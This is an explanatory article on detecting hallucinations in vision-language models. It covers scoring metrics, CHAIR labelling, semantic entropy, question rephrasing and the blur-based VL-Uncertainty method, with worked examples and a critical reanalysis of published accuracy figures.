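# Detecting hallucinations in vision-language models with perturbed images, and without repeated sampling

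## Vision-language models, hallucination and how detectors are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and draft reports on medical scans. Sometimes a VLM hallucinates, meaning that its text mentions things the image does not contain. Hallucination detection means finding such content automatically, either while the model writes or afterwards. A detector scores the answer but does not correct it. A system can use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, refer the question to a person or pass it to a stronger model.

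Many detectors ask the model the same question several times, sometimes with slightly altered images, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. This multiplies the computation needed for each question. Sampling-free detectors check an answer without generating any more text, using the model's probabilities, its internal states or an extra pass over the finished answer. Whether they can replace repeated sampling has to be tested, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers define hallucination and score the detectors.

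### From image to answer

Suppose a photograph shows a woman with a closed umbrella in front of the glass pyramid of the Louvre, and a user asks, "What is the woman holding, and where is she?" *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision-language model (VLM) usually processes such an input. An image encoder turns patches of the photograph into lists of numbers called embeddings. A projector converts these into image tokens, which have the same form that a language model uses for words. The question also becomes a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a stage called prefill, a decoder, which is a language model made of stacked layers, processes all the tokens together before it writes anything. The computation this stage takes matters when a detector asks the same question with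 a second image.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. The decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token. That token is added to the input, and the decoder runs again. Each step produces a probability distribution p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *x* is the image and the prompt, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. A complete answer is called a generation, and producing one takes many forward passes, or runs of the network. Scoring an existing answer takes only one forward pass, because all its tokens are already known.

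In the formula, each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. The text alone can make a false word likely, which is one way a hallucination can arise. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) expresses this language prior as an inequality in which neither probability is conditioned on the image: P(hallucinated answer | question) > P(true answer | question).

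Temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring token. The decoder divides the raw scores by the temperature T before it converts them into probabilities. If "umbrella" has a raw score of 3, "cane" has a raw score of 2, and we ignore all other words, the probabilities at T = 1 are 73% and 27%. At T = 0.1 they are 99.995% and 0.005%, so the model will write "umbrella" practically every time, and the probabilities barely reflect its uncertainty between the two words. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) generate the answers they want to check at T = 0.1 and draw their additional samples at T = 1.

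### What counts as a hallucination

Four possible replies to the question about the woman show where the boundaries run.

- "She is holding a dog's lead outside the Louvre in Paris." There is no lead in the photograph. This is a hallucination.
- "I cannot tell." A grader with the reference answer in hand will mark this as incorrect, yet it asserts nothing that the image fails to support.
- "She is holding an umbrella outside the Louvre in Paris," where the model gave "umbrella" 50% and "cane" 45%. The answer is uncertain, and it is also correct.
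- "She is holding an umbrella outside the Louvre in Madrid." The model recognised the building and got the city wrong, which is an error of world knowledge.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers the Madrid answer. It counts any inconsistency with the input as a faithfulness hallucination and any inconsistency with established world knowledge as a factuality hallucination. The narrower sense of hallucination, content that the image does not support, corresponds to the first kind. The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. One of the survey's examples of a factuality error is a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, but such a model may have overlooked the glass in the image, which would be a faithfulness error.

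"Does not support" also covers two cases, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates. An intrinsic object hallucination is an object that the image rules out, like the dog's lead. An extrinsic one is an object that the image neither shows nor rules out, such as a passport in the woman's closed bag.

Many detectors measure a model's uncertainty, but a model can be unsure of a correct answer or confident in a wrong one. A detector that measures only uncertainty will find hallucinations to the extent that they coincide with uncertainty, and will miss those that the model writes with confidence.

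Most comparisons of detectors in question answering do not measure hallucination directly. Seifi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the answer is correct. They call this error detection because the incorrect long answers include omissions and over-cautious refusals as well as fabrications. For short and multiple-choice answers, they hold that an incorrect answer is the same as a hallucination. That seems too broad for a benchmark like MMMU, a set of college-level questions across many subjects, where a model can read a diagram correctly and still reach the wrong option through faulty reasoning.

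### What a detector reads and what it returns

Some detectors judge a whole response, while others judge individual sentences, factual claims or tokens. The choice matters much more for captions than for one-word answers. Park and colleagues built their HalLoc dataset by having GPT-4 insert hallucinations into existing texts. Its captions average 57.5 words, of which 2.7 are hallucinated, so rejecting a whole caption would also discard the roughly 95% of words that are sound. Its question-answering samples average about one word, so judging the whole answer is usually the same as judging a single word.

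A detector can output a yes or no, or a number. A number is more useful because the operator can choose the threshold for flagging a hallucination. Detectors that work on captions typically score each token as the model generates it. When an object name spans several tokens, Chen and colleagues, in their study of internal signals, use the score of the first token, and only at the object's first mention in the caption. To score a whole answer, a detector has to combine the token scores, usually by taking their mean or maximum.

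Detectors also differ in how much of the model they need to see:

- Text only. The detector works with what the model writes. It can ask the model to state its confidence, hand the answer to another model for checking, or compare several sampled answers, as semantic entropy does when it measures how far they differ in meaning. This works with any model, including commercial ones behind an interface.
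- Output probabilities. The detector also reads the distribution from which the model picked each token. Seifi and colleagues treat these methods as unavailable for closed models.
- Internal states. The detector reads the embeddings inside the decoder's layers, or the attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on every other. In practice this requires a model whose weights the operator can run.

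Papers often call detectors "black-box" or "white-box" instead, but they define these terms differently. The survey by Chen and colleagues restricts "black-box" to methods that use text alone. The study of internal signals also includes methods that use output probabilities, so a detector that relies on those probabilities can carry either label.

### Four ways to keep score

The table lists ten hypothetical answers, ordered by a detector's score for how likely each is to be wrong. Six are right and four are wrong. The last column gives the error rate users would see if the system released the answer in that row and every answer with a lower score, and withheld the rest.

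| Answer | Suspicion | Truth | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | wrong | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| B | 0.80 | right | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| C | 0.70 | wrong | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| D | 0.60 | wrong | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| E | 0.50 | right | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| F | 0.40 | right | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| G | 0.30 | right | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| H | 0.25 | wrong | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| I | 0.20 | right | 0 of 2 (0%) |
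| J | 0.10 | right | 0 of 1 (0%) |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. The four wrong answers (A, C, D and H) and six right ones make 24 pairs. A scores above all six right answers, C and D above five each, and H above two. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, whatever the proportion of wrong answers.

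**AUPRC** (area under the precision-recall curve) measures how many of the answers a detector flags are actually wrong, averaged over different cutoffs. If we go down the table and stop at each wrong answer, the share of wrong answers so far is 1 of 1, 2 of 3, 3 of 4 and 4 of 8. The average of these, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.73. A random detector scores about the same as the overall share of wrong answers, here 0.40. AUPRC is most informative when errors are rare, as they are among the objects in captions, because a detector can then have a high AUROC even if many of its flags are false alarms. Across the six VLMs in the main experiments of the internal-signals study, between 15% and 26% of the scored objects were hallucinated. One attention-based detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open VLM, but an AUPRC of only 0.51, against 0.23 for guessing.

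**Accuracy at a fixed threshold** measures how often the detector's decisions are right. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags A, B, C and D. It catches three errors, raises one false alarm and misses H, so eight of ten decisions are right. This score should be compared with the model's own accuracy, here 60%, because a detector that never flags anything would score the same as the model. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the twelve VLMs that Seifi and colleagues tested were right 84.9% of the time on average, and the best detector reached 85.7%. Choosing the threshold on the test answers inflates the detector's measured accuracy. Seifi and colleagues set theirs on up to 60 questions from each benchmark, pooled together, and applied it unchanged to every benchmark.

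**Coverage at 20% risk** is the largest share of questions a system can answer while at most 20% of its answers are wrong. In the table, the system can answer E and everything below it with one error in six answers, so coverage is 0.6. Adding D would raise the error rate to 29%.

Even a perfect detector cannot always reach a coverage of 1. It would release all the right answers, a share *a* of the total, and then wrong ones until they reached the permitted risk, a share *r* of the answers released. As Seifi and colleagues point out, its coverage would then be *a*/(1 − *r*). With 60% accuracy and 20% risk, the maximum is 0.75. The models in their study were right on 56% to 69% of questions, depending on the length of the answers, so the maximum at the same risk ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. A more accurate model will therefore raise coverage even if the detector stays the same.

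Two detectors with the same AUROC can have different coverage. Suppose another detector orders the ten answers, from most to least suspicious, as wrong, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right. It also ranks the wrong answer as more suspicious than the right one in 18 of the 24 pairs, so its AUROC is again 0.75. But the system can release only the last three answers before the error rate passes 20%, so coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In deployment, where the detector places the wrong answers it finds less suspicious matters more than its average ranking.

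### Where the labels come from

All four measures require knowing which answers are wrong. People rarely check thousands of answers by hand, so studies of question answering tend to use another language model as judge, and studies of captions tend to use a word-matching procedure called CHAIR. AUROCs from the two kinds of study are not comparable because they measure the detection of different errors.

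Seifi and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the VLM's answer, but not the image, and returns yes or no on whether the two answers match in meaning. It therefore cannot distinguish a fabrication from an omission, and it may mark a long answer as incorrect because of one false claim. It will also tend to penalise a true detail that conflicts with an incomplete reference.

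The error rate of such judges is hard to estimate in general. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that GPT-4's hallucination scores agreed with human annotators in 94% of cases on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 handwritten questions where the judge grades the degree of hallucination. Even a low rate of disagreement can change results on a small benchmark such as LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions and is one of the long-answer benchmarks in the comparison by Seifi and colleagues. If a judge mislabelled answer H in the table as right, the detector's AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 with no change in the detector.

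*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). CHAIR uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined objects from 80 categories. It splits a caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It treats "hot dog" as one item so that it doesn't match "dog". CHAIR counts an object in the caption as hallucinated if it appears neither among the outlined objects nor in the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It uses both sources because with either one alone it reported more hallucinations, many of them false.

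Two rates follow from the matching:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose the photograph at the Louvre shows no fountain and is captioned "A woman with an umbrella and a dog stands by a fountain." CHAIR finds a person, an umbrella and a dog in the caption but misses the fountain. It marks only the dog as hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1. Detector research needs the marks for individual objects. *MetaToken* (2024), for example, labels each true object 0 and each hallucinated one 1.

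CHAIR misses the fountain because it is not among the 80 categories. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that the calculation depends on a list of objects fixed in advance. CHAIR also doesn't check attributes or relations, so a caption that calls a red umbrella blue passes as correct. It can also flag correct words as hallucinations, because it matches words without their context. The internal-signals study found that CHAIR regularly marked "orange" as a hallucinated fruit where the caption meant the colour. The study's main results exclude the word, but it reports that its findings hold with the word included.

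## Why inconsistent answers are taken as a sign of hallucination

Suppose a user asks a VLM five times what the woman at the Louvre is holding, and it answers "an umbrella" three times and "a cane" twice. The answers conflict, so some of them must be wrong, and the user can conclude this without seeing the photograph. Treating the conflict as a sign of hallucination goes further, and rests on three premises:

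1. A model that has read the answer off the image will repeat it when asked again.
2. A model that is guessing will give different answers.
3. A guessed answer is likely to be a hallucination.

"Guessing" here means that the image does not determine the model's answer. But a model may also vary its answers when it has read the image correctly, or repeat the same guess or misreading every time.

### The argument in text models

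The argument comes from work on text-only language models. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates it with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text probably mentions him many times. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and the model writes one of them anyway. If we sample several completions of the second sentence, we will see different professions, even if the model's owner hides the probabilities.

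To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them. They sampled 20 more passages on each subject and scored each original sentence by how well the samples supported it. In the most accurate version, they asked ChatGPT whether each sampled passage supported the sentence and used the share of "no" answers as the score. This reached an AUPRC of 0.93, against 0.73 for guessing and 0.88 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. A version that needed much less computation, which scored each sentence by how rare its rarest word was in the samples, reached 0.86.

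The same method did less well on the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Its AUPRC was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for guessing. The figure rose to 0.65 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Agreement among samples was therefore a poorer guide than a reliable text, possibly because some inventions recurred across samples.

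### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to ignore such differences. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Semantic entropy combines the two answers that mean Paris, which lowers the value to 0.33.

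The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also generate one answer at 0.1, and this is the one they mark as right or wrong.
2. Test entailment in both directions. A second model judges whether answer A implies answer B and whether B implies A. It sees the question as well, because "Paris" implies nothing by itself. The small classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used agreed with their manual labels in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another.
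3. Cluster. An answer joins an existing semantic cluster if it and the cluster's first member imply each other. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Compute the entropy. If p(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, then semantic entropy = −Σ p(*c*) ln p(*c*), where the sum runs over all clusters.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate p(*c*) from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete version in which p(*c*) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the cluster. This version works with models that return only text, and they found that it performs about as well.

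Take five answers to "What is the woman holding?":

- "An umbrella."
- "She is holding an umbrella."
- "A cane."
- "It's an umbrella."
- "A walking stick."

The first answer starts a cluster. The second joins it, since each implies the other in the context of the question. "A cane" starts a second cluster, "It's an umbrella" joins the first, and "a walking stick" joins the second. The clusters hold three and two answers, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. If we had counted the five different wordings separately, the entropy would have been 1.61.

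Five answers can divide into clusters in only seven ways, so the detector can return only seven scores:

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

The score can depend on how strictly two answers are judged to have the same meaning. If the second answer had been "a closed umbrella", it would imply "an umbrella" but not be implied by it. A strict entailment test would therefore put it in its own cluster, and the score would rise from 0.67 to 1.05 even though the model's uncertainty about the object had not increased.

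The score is also calculated for the question, not for any one answer. It is 0.67 whether the user receives "a cane" or "an umbrella", even though "an umbrella" is the more common answer among the samples. SelfCheckGPT instead compares the samples with the specific sentence being checked.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. Its AUROC for detecting incorrect answers was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on six newer models and five datasets, where its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning.

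These results support the argument when a model answers from memory, but it is less clear how far they apply when it reads the answer from an image. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that came with some of their questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. A visual question is more like a CoQA question, because the input usually contains the material needed to answer it.

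### When right answers vary

Clustering deals with differences in wording, but some questions have several correct answers with different meanings. A VLM asked "What can you see?" might reply "a woman", "a glass pyramid" and "an umbrella". All three are true and none implies another, so semantic entropy is at its maximum for three answers.

Even a narrow question can cause a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The clustering treated these as different answers, so the detector wrongly flagged the answer.

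Longer texts make the problem worse, because two correct answers can cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues note that if a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. To avoid this, they split each biography into factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and computed the entropy over these and the original claim. On 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people, this method distinguished false claims from true ones better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. Image captions pose the same difficulty, since two correct captions can mention different objects.

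In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the process that produces the data, which more data will not remove, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance, which more data can in principle reduce. The variety of good answers to "What can you see?" is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, while a guess about John Smith's profession is closer to epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy returns one number for both, so it is most useful when a question has only one right answer. However, the distinction is not always sharp, and Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the same variability can count as either type, depending on the choice of model.

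### The same wrong answer every time

A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic errors of reasoning, because a model tends to repeat these.

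A VLM can hallucinate consistently for at least two reasons. Its language prior may lead it to answer "blue" every time it is asked the color of the sky in a photograph of an orange sky. It may also misperceive the image. If the image encoder represents a folded umbrella as something like a cane, the decoder may answer "a cane" every time. In both cases semantic entropy is 0, the same as when the model perceives the image clearly and always answers correctly.

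The figures from Kuhn and colleagues give an idea of how common such errors can be in text models. They sampled ten answers to each CoQA question. For the questions that the model got wrong, the answers fell into 1.77 clusters on average. Every question has at least one cluster, so an average of 1.77 means that at least 23% of these questions had exactly one. For those questions, the classifier labelled all ten answers as having the same meaning.

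Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that as text models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or become more so. If that also holds for VLMs, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on self-consistent errors. To improve detection, the study adds evidence from the internal states of a second model, because different models often make different self-consistent errors.

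Short answers add a further difficulty, particularly for VLMs, because many visual questions call for only a word or two. A single token may then decide the whole answer, which leaves the samples little opportunity to differ. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%, five independent samples will all repeat it 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and ten samples will do so 60% of the time. The detector will therefore usually miss the model's uncertainty.

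These ties also limit what an operator can achieve by moving the threshold. Suppose all five answers agree on 70 of 100 questions, and 14 of those 70 agreed answers are wrong. All 70 have a score of 0, so the detector can't distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones. The system can withhold its answers to the other 30 questions, but 20% of the answers it gives will still be wrong, and a stricter threshold can't lower that rate.

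Raising the temperature makes the sampled answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. The alternative is to change the input. For instance, *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image and rewords the question, on the assumption that a confident model will give the same answer throughout.

### Rephrasing the question

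Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, changed only the question. The VLM first answers the original question. A smaller model then uses the image and that answer to write new questions that should have the same answer. The VLM answers up to five of these, and its consistency is the share of replies that match the original answer. The method needs no access to the VLM's probabilities or internal states.

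They tested two small VLMs, BLIP and ALBEF, on three sets of questions. VQAv2 resembles the models' training data, OK-VQA requires outside knowledge, and AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to make strong models fail. They also tested an 11-billion-parameter version of BLIP-2 and found that a question generator of about 200 million parameters could still identify its risky answers.

On OK-VQA, consistent answers were more reliable. When BLIP ranked all its answers by its own confidence, coverage at 20% risk was 25%. Among the questions where all five rephrasings gave the same answer, it was 44%. For ALBEF, the figures were 21% and 47%. But BLIP's consistent group made up only about 40% of OK-VQA, so requiring full agreement would have reduced its coverage of the whole dataset at that risk from 25% to roughly 18%.

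On AdVQA the consistency check hardly helped. BLIP's coverage at 20% risk was 0.01 whether or not its answers to the rephrasings agreed, and at 30% risk coverage fell from 0.09 to 0.04 in the fully consistent group. BLIP gave many of its wrong answers here with high confidence. Rewording the question does not help much when the model makes the same mistake under every wording.

The way the smaller model writes its questions may contribute to this. It works backwards from the VLM's answer, so a wrong answer can shape the questions meant to test it. Given a surfing photograph and the answer "unicorns", it produced "what animals are painted on the surfboard?", which invites another false answer. Its questions can also drift from the original one. For the answer "1", it produced "what is white on the ground?", and a different reply to that would not be evidence of an error. Khan and Fu acknowledge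 that many of the rephrasings are not valid, and are surprised that the method works despite them.

### Failures of seeing and failures of knowing

Whether a model repeats an error may depend on the error's cause. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) study questions that require a VLM to recognise something and then recall a fact about it. One example shows Mukden Palace in Shenyang and asks for its location. The model answers "Beijing" because it mistakes the palace for the Forbidden City. In another, the model recognises a pale tussock moth but wrongly places its native range in North America.

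Vo and colleagues separate such cases by testing each VLM in stages. They ask whether the image shows the correct entity, then whether it shows each of three wrong ones. A model that answers yes to the first question and no to the others has recognised the entity. If it still answers the original question incorrectly, they repeat that question with the entity named. A correct answer then suggests that the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the image, while another error suggests that it had not stored the fact.

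If the consistency argument is right, models should behave differently in these cases. A model that confidently mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City will probably say "Beijing" every time, because it knows where the Forbidden City is. A model that recognises the moth but knows nothing about its range should give varying answers, like the model completing the sentence about John Smith. Repeated sampling should therefore work best for detecting gaps in knowledge. However, the palace error matters most for hallucination in the narrower sense, because there the model has misread the image.

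Vo and colleagues found that gaps in knowledge were common in the four VLMs they tested. For plants and animals, unknown facts accounted for 51% to 64% of the examples and unrecognised entities for 6% to 26%. For celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the figures were about 37% and 9% to 23%. Yet when a model had recognised the entity, the measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even with the best measure picked separately for each VLM, the average AUPRC for finding right answers was 0.31, against 0.30 for guessing. A probe of the model's internal states, taken before it generated any text, reached 0.63.

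This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found in text models. The two studies use different tasks and measures, and the VLMs were right on at most 35% of the questions in either dataset. The right and wrong answers may have been equally stable or equally variable, and we can't tell which from the AUPRC. The labels are also approximate because, as Vo and colleagues note, a model can pass the recognition test while representing the entity too coarsely to answer a detailed question about it.

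The same measures did little to distinguish failures to recognise the entity from failures to recall facts about it. The best measure averaged an AUPRC of 0.78 for predicting whether the VLM had recognised the entity, against 0.75 for guessing. An operator therefore cannot tell from inconsistent answers whether the user should take a clearer photograph or look up the fact.

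## Perturbing the image without changing the right answer

Rewording the question may not expose an error in reading the image, so some detectors compare the model's answers on several slightly altered copies of the image. Every copy must have the same correct answer, or a model that reads each one correctly will give different answers and the detector will raise a false alarm.

### What the change has to preserve

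A meaning-preserving perturbation is a change to the image that should leave the correct answer as it was. The same change can meet this condition for one question and fail it for another:

- Blur, when the question is about small print. A mild blur leaves the woman, the umbrella and the pyramid easy to recognise, but it can make the brand name on the umbrella's handle illegible. The name itself has not changed, but the image no longer shows it, so the correct reply is now "I cannot read it".
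- A mirror flip, when the question is about left and right. The flip reverses the answer to "Which hand is she using?" and has no effect on "What is she holding?"
- A crop, when the question is about number. If five people are in the photograph and one stands at the edge, a small crop can change the correct count to four. A crop that removes only sky does no harm.
- A change of colours, when the question is about colour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, a benchmark for uncertainty measures in VLMs, include an edit that inverts nearly every pixel value. They warn that the original answer to a colour question may no longer describe the edited image, although a count would still be correct.

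The strength of a perturbation matters as well as its type. Wang and colleagues applied a blur with a radius of 10 pixels to scenes from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, answered 98.7% of the counting questions correctly on the original scenes. Under the blur, 49.3% of all its counting answers changed from right to wrong, compared with only 4.7% when the scenes were darkened to a fifth of their brightness. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people could still answer the questions, so some blurred scenes may no longer show what the model had to count. Either way, the model's original answer was correct, but a detector that relies on consistency would treat the change as a sign of hallucination.

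### How VL-Uncertainty works

Zhang and colleagues classify perturbations by whether they preserve meaning, regardless of the question being asked. They count blur as meaning-preserving because it neither adds nor removes objects and leaves positions, colours and shapes unchanged. They compare blurring an image to a nearsighted person taking off their glasses. If the person still recognises an object, they were probably sure of it to begin with.

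VL-Uncertainty checks an answer in six steps:

1. Answer. The VLM answers the original question about the original image at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer to be checked.
2. Blur. The detector makes five copies of the image with Gaussian blur, at radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.
3. Paraphrase. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, rewrites the question five times at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Higher temperatures tend to produce freer rewordings.
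4. Pair by strength. The mildest blur goes with the paraphrase written at the lowest temperature, and so on up to the strongest of each. The VLM answers each pair once, at a higher temperature than in the first step.
5. Cluster. The small language model groups the answers by meaning, and the detector computes their discrete semantic entropy.
6. Decide. If the entropy is above 1, the detector flags the original answer as a hallucination.

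With five answers and natural logarithms, as in the earlier table of cluster sizes, the entropy exceeds the threshold of 1 only when no meaning accounts for more than two answers. Wang and colleagues reimplement the method with base-2 logarithms, and in their version the entropy exceeds 1 whenever there are at least three meanings. Under both versions, three answers of "an umbrella" and two of "a cane" count as reliable, because two clusters can never bring the entropy above 1. The same is true of every answer to a yes-or-no question if the model answers only "yes" or "no".

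Zhang and colleagues pair the perturbations by strength to get a mixture of easy and hard pairs, so that an uncertain model answers the easy ones correctly and the hard ones incorrectly. If every pair were hard, the VLM might give the same wrong answer to all five, and the entropy would be 0. But a model can also answer correctly from the sharp image and fail only when the blur gets too strong. Its answers would then vary in the same way, even though its original answer was right.

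### The results on MM-Vet

MM-Vet is a set of 218 questions that take free-form answers and combine skills such as recognition, spatial reasoning and reading text in the image. Zhang and colleagues used it to separate the effects of the two kinds of perturbation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM. They scored the detector by its accuracy at the threshold of 1.

| What varies across the five answers | Accuracy | Correct decisions out of 218 |
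|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only (semantic entropy) | 72.48% | 158 |
| Sampling and paraphrases | 74.31% | 162 |
| Sampling and blur | 77.06% | 168 |
| Sampling, blur and paraphrases | 82.11% | 179 |

With 218 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points at 82.11% and ±6 at 72.48%. But the detectors classified the same answers, so whether a gain is statistically significant depends on how often they disagreed. The combined gain of 21 questions would be significant unless the full method and semantic entropy disagreed on close to half of the 218. The gain of ten from blur alone would be significant only if the detectors disagreed on about 20 or fewer. The gain of four from paraphrases alone would not be significant for any number of disagreements.

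A larger problem is that accuracy at a fixed threshold rewards a detector for flagging more answers whenever the model is usually wrong. A detector that flagged everything would be right each time the model was wrong, so its accuracy would be 100% minus the model's own. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often LLaVA-1.5-7B was right on MM-Vet, but we can work out the comparison for several possibilities:

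| Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from flagging every answer | Rows of the previous table that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | None |
| 20% | 80% | Blur and paraphrases together |
| 25% | 75% | Blur alone, and both together |
| 30% | 70% | All four |

The results for GAVIE, a baseline that uses a strong VLM to grade the answers, give a clue to the true figure. GAVIE's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 23.39%, and the most likely way to score so far below half is to accept nearly every answer when most are wrong. If GAVIE did that, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about 23% of the time, and flagging every answer as a hallucination would have scored about 77%. That is the same as blur alone, better than semantic entropy, and about 5 points below the full method.

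Perturbation tends to make answers more varied, which raises the entropy and produces more flags. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more of a weak model's answers rather than from better telling right answers from wrong ones. VL-Uncertainty scored higher than semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten VLMs and four benchmarks, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gains on different benchmarks is consistent with this explanation. On MM-Vet the gains ranged from 0.9 to 11.0 points. On ScienceQA, where several of the models are usually right and extra flags are more likely to be mistakes, the gain was 2.2 points or less for nine of the ten models.

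### How far the result depends on the settings

Zhang and colleagues also tried 42 alternative settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the same 218 questions. The best of them reached 78.90%. Some of the changes were small but cost a good deal of accuracy:

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 82.11% |
| Blur radii from 0.1 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1 | 75.69% |
| Blur radii from 0.6 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1 | 74.31% |
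| Blur radii from 0.5 to 2.5, in steps of 0.5 | 76.15% |
| Each blur paired with the next paraphrase along | 72.94% |
| Simpler instruction ("Please rephrase it.") | 72.48% |
| Language model with 0.5 billion parameters | 50.92% |
| Language model with 1.5 billion parameters | 69.27% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 73.39% |

Radii from 0.6 to 1.0 did worse than both the weaker set and the published one, although we would expect them to fall between the two if the method worked by measuring how the VLM responds to blur. Zhang and colleagues suggest that closely spaced radii don't make the copies different enough, but the radii from 0.1 to 0.5 have the same spacing. It is just as puzzling that the detector makes 20 fewer correct decisions when the paraphrases are moved along by one place, since four of the five blurred images then get a paraphrase written at a temperature only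 0.1 higher.

The language model's results are also difficult to explain by its size, because accuracy rises up to 3 billion parameters and then falls by almost 9 points. Zhang and colleagues think the 7-billion-parameter model adds unnecessary details to its paraphrases. The drop may also have another cause, because in their setup the same language model clusters the answers and judges whether the VLM's original answer is correct. If they replaced the model in all three roles, the correctness labels changed along with the detector, and the four accuracies are not comparable.

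The 82.11% is probably inflated, because choosing the best of many settings on the test questions tends to raise the result. The alternatives suggest that a new user with slightly different settings should expect a score in the mid-70s on this model, close to the 72.48% for semantic entropy. The other nine VLMs are a fairer test because the 42 alternatives were not run on them. Their average gain on MM-Vet was 6 points, although the problem with the fixed threshold also applies to them.

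### Whether preserving meaning makes the difference

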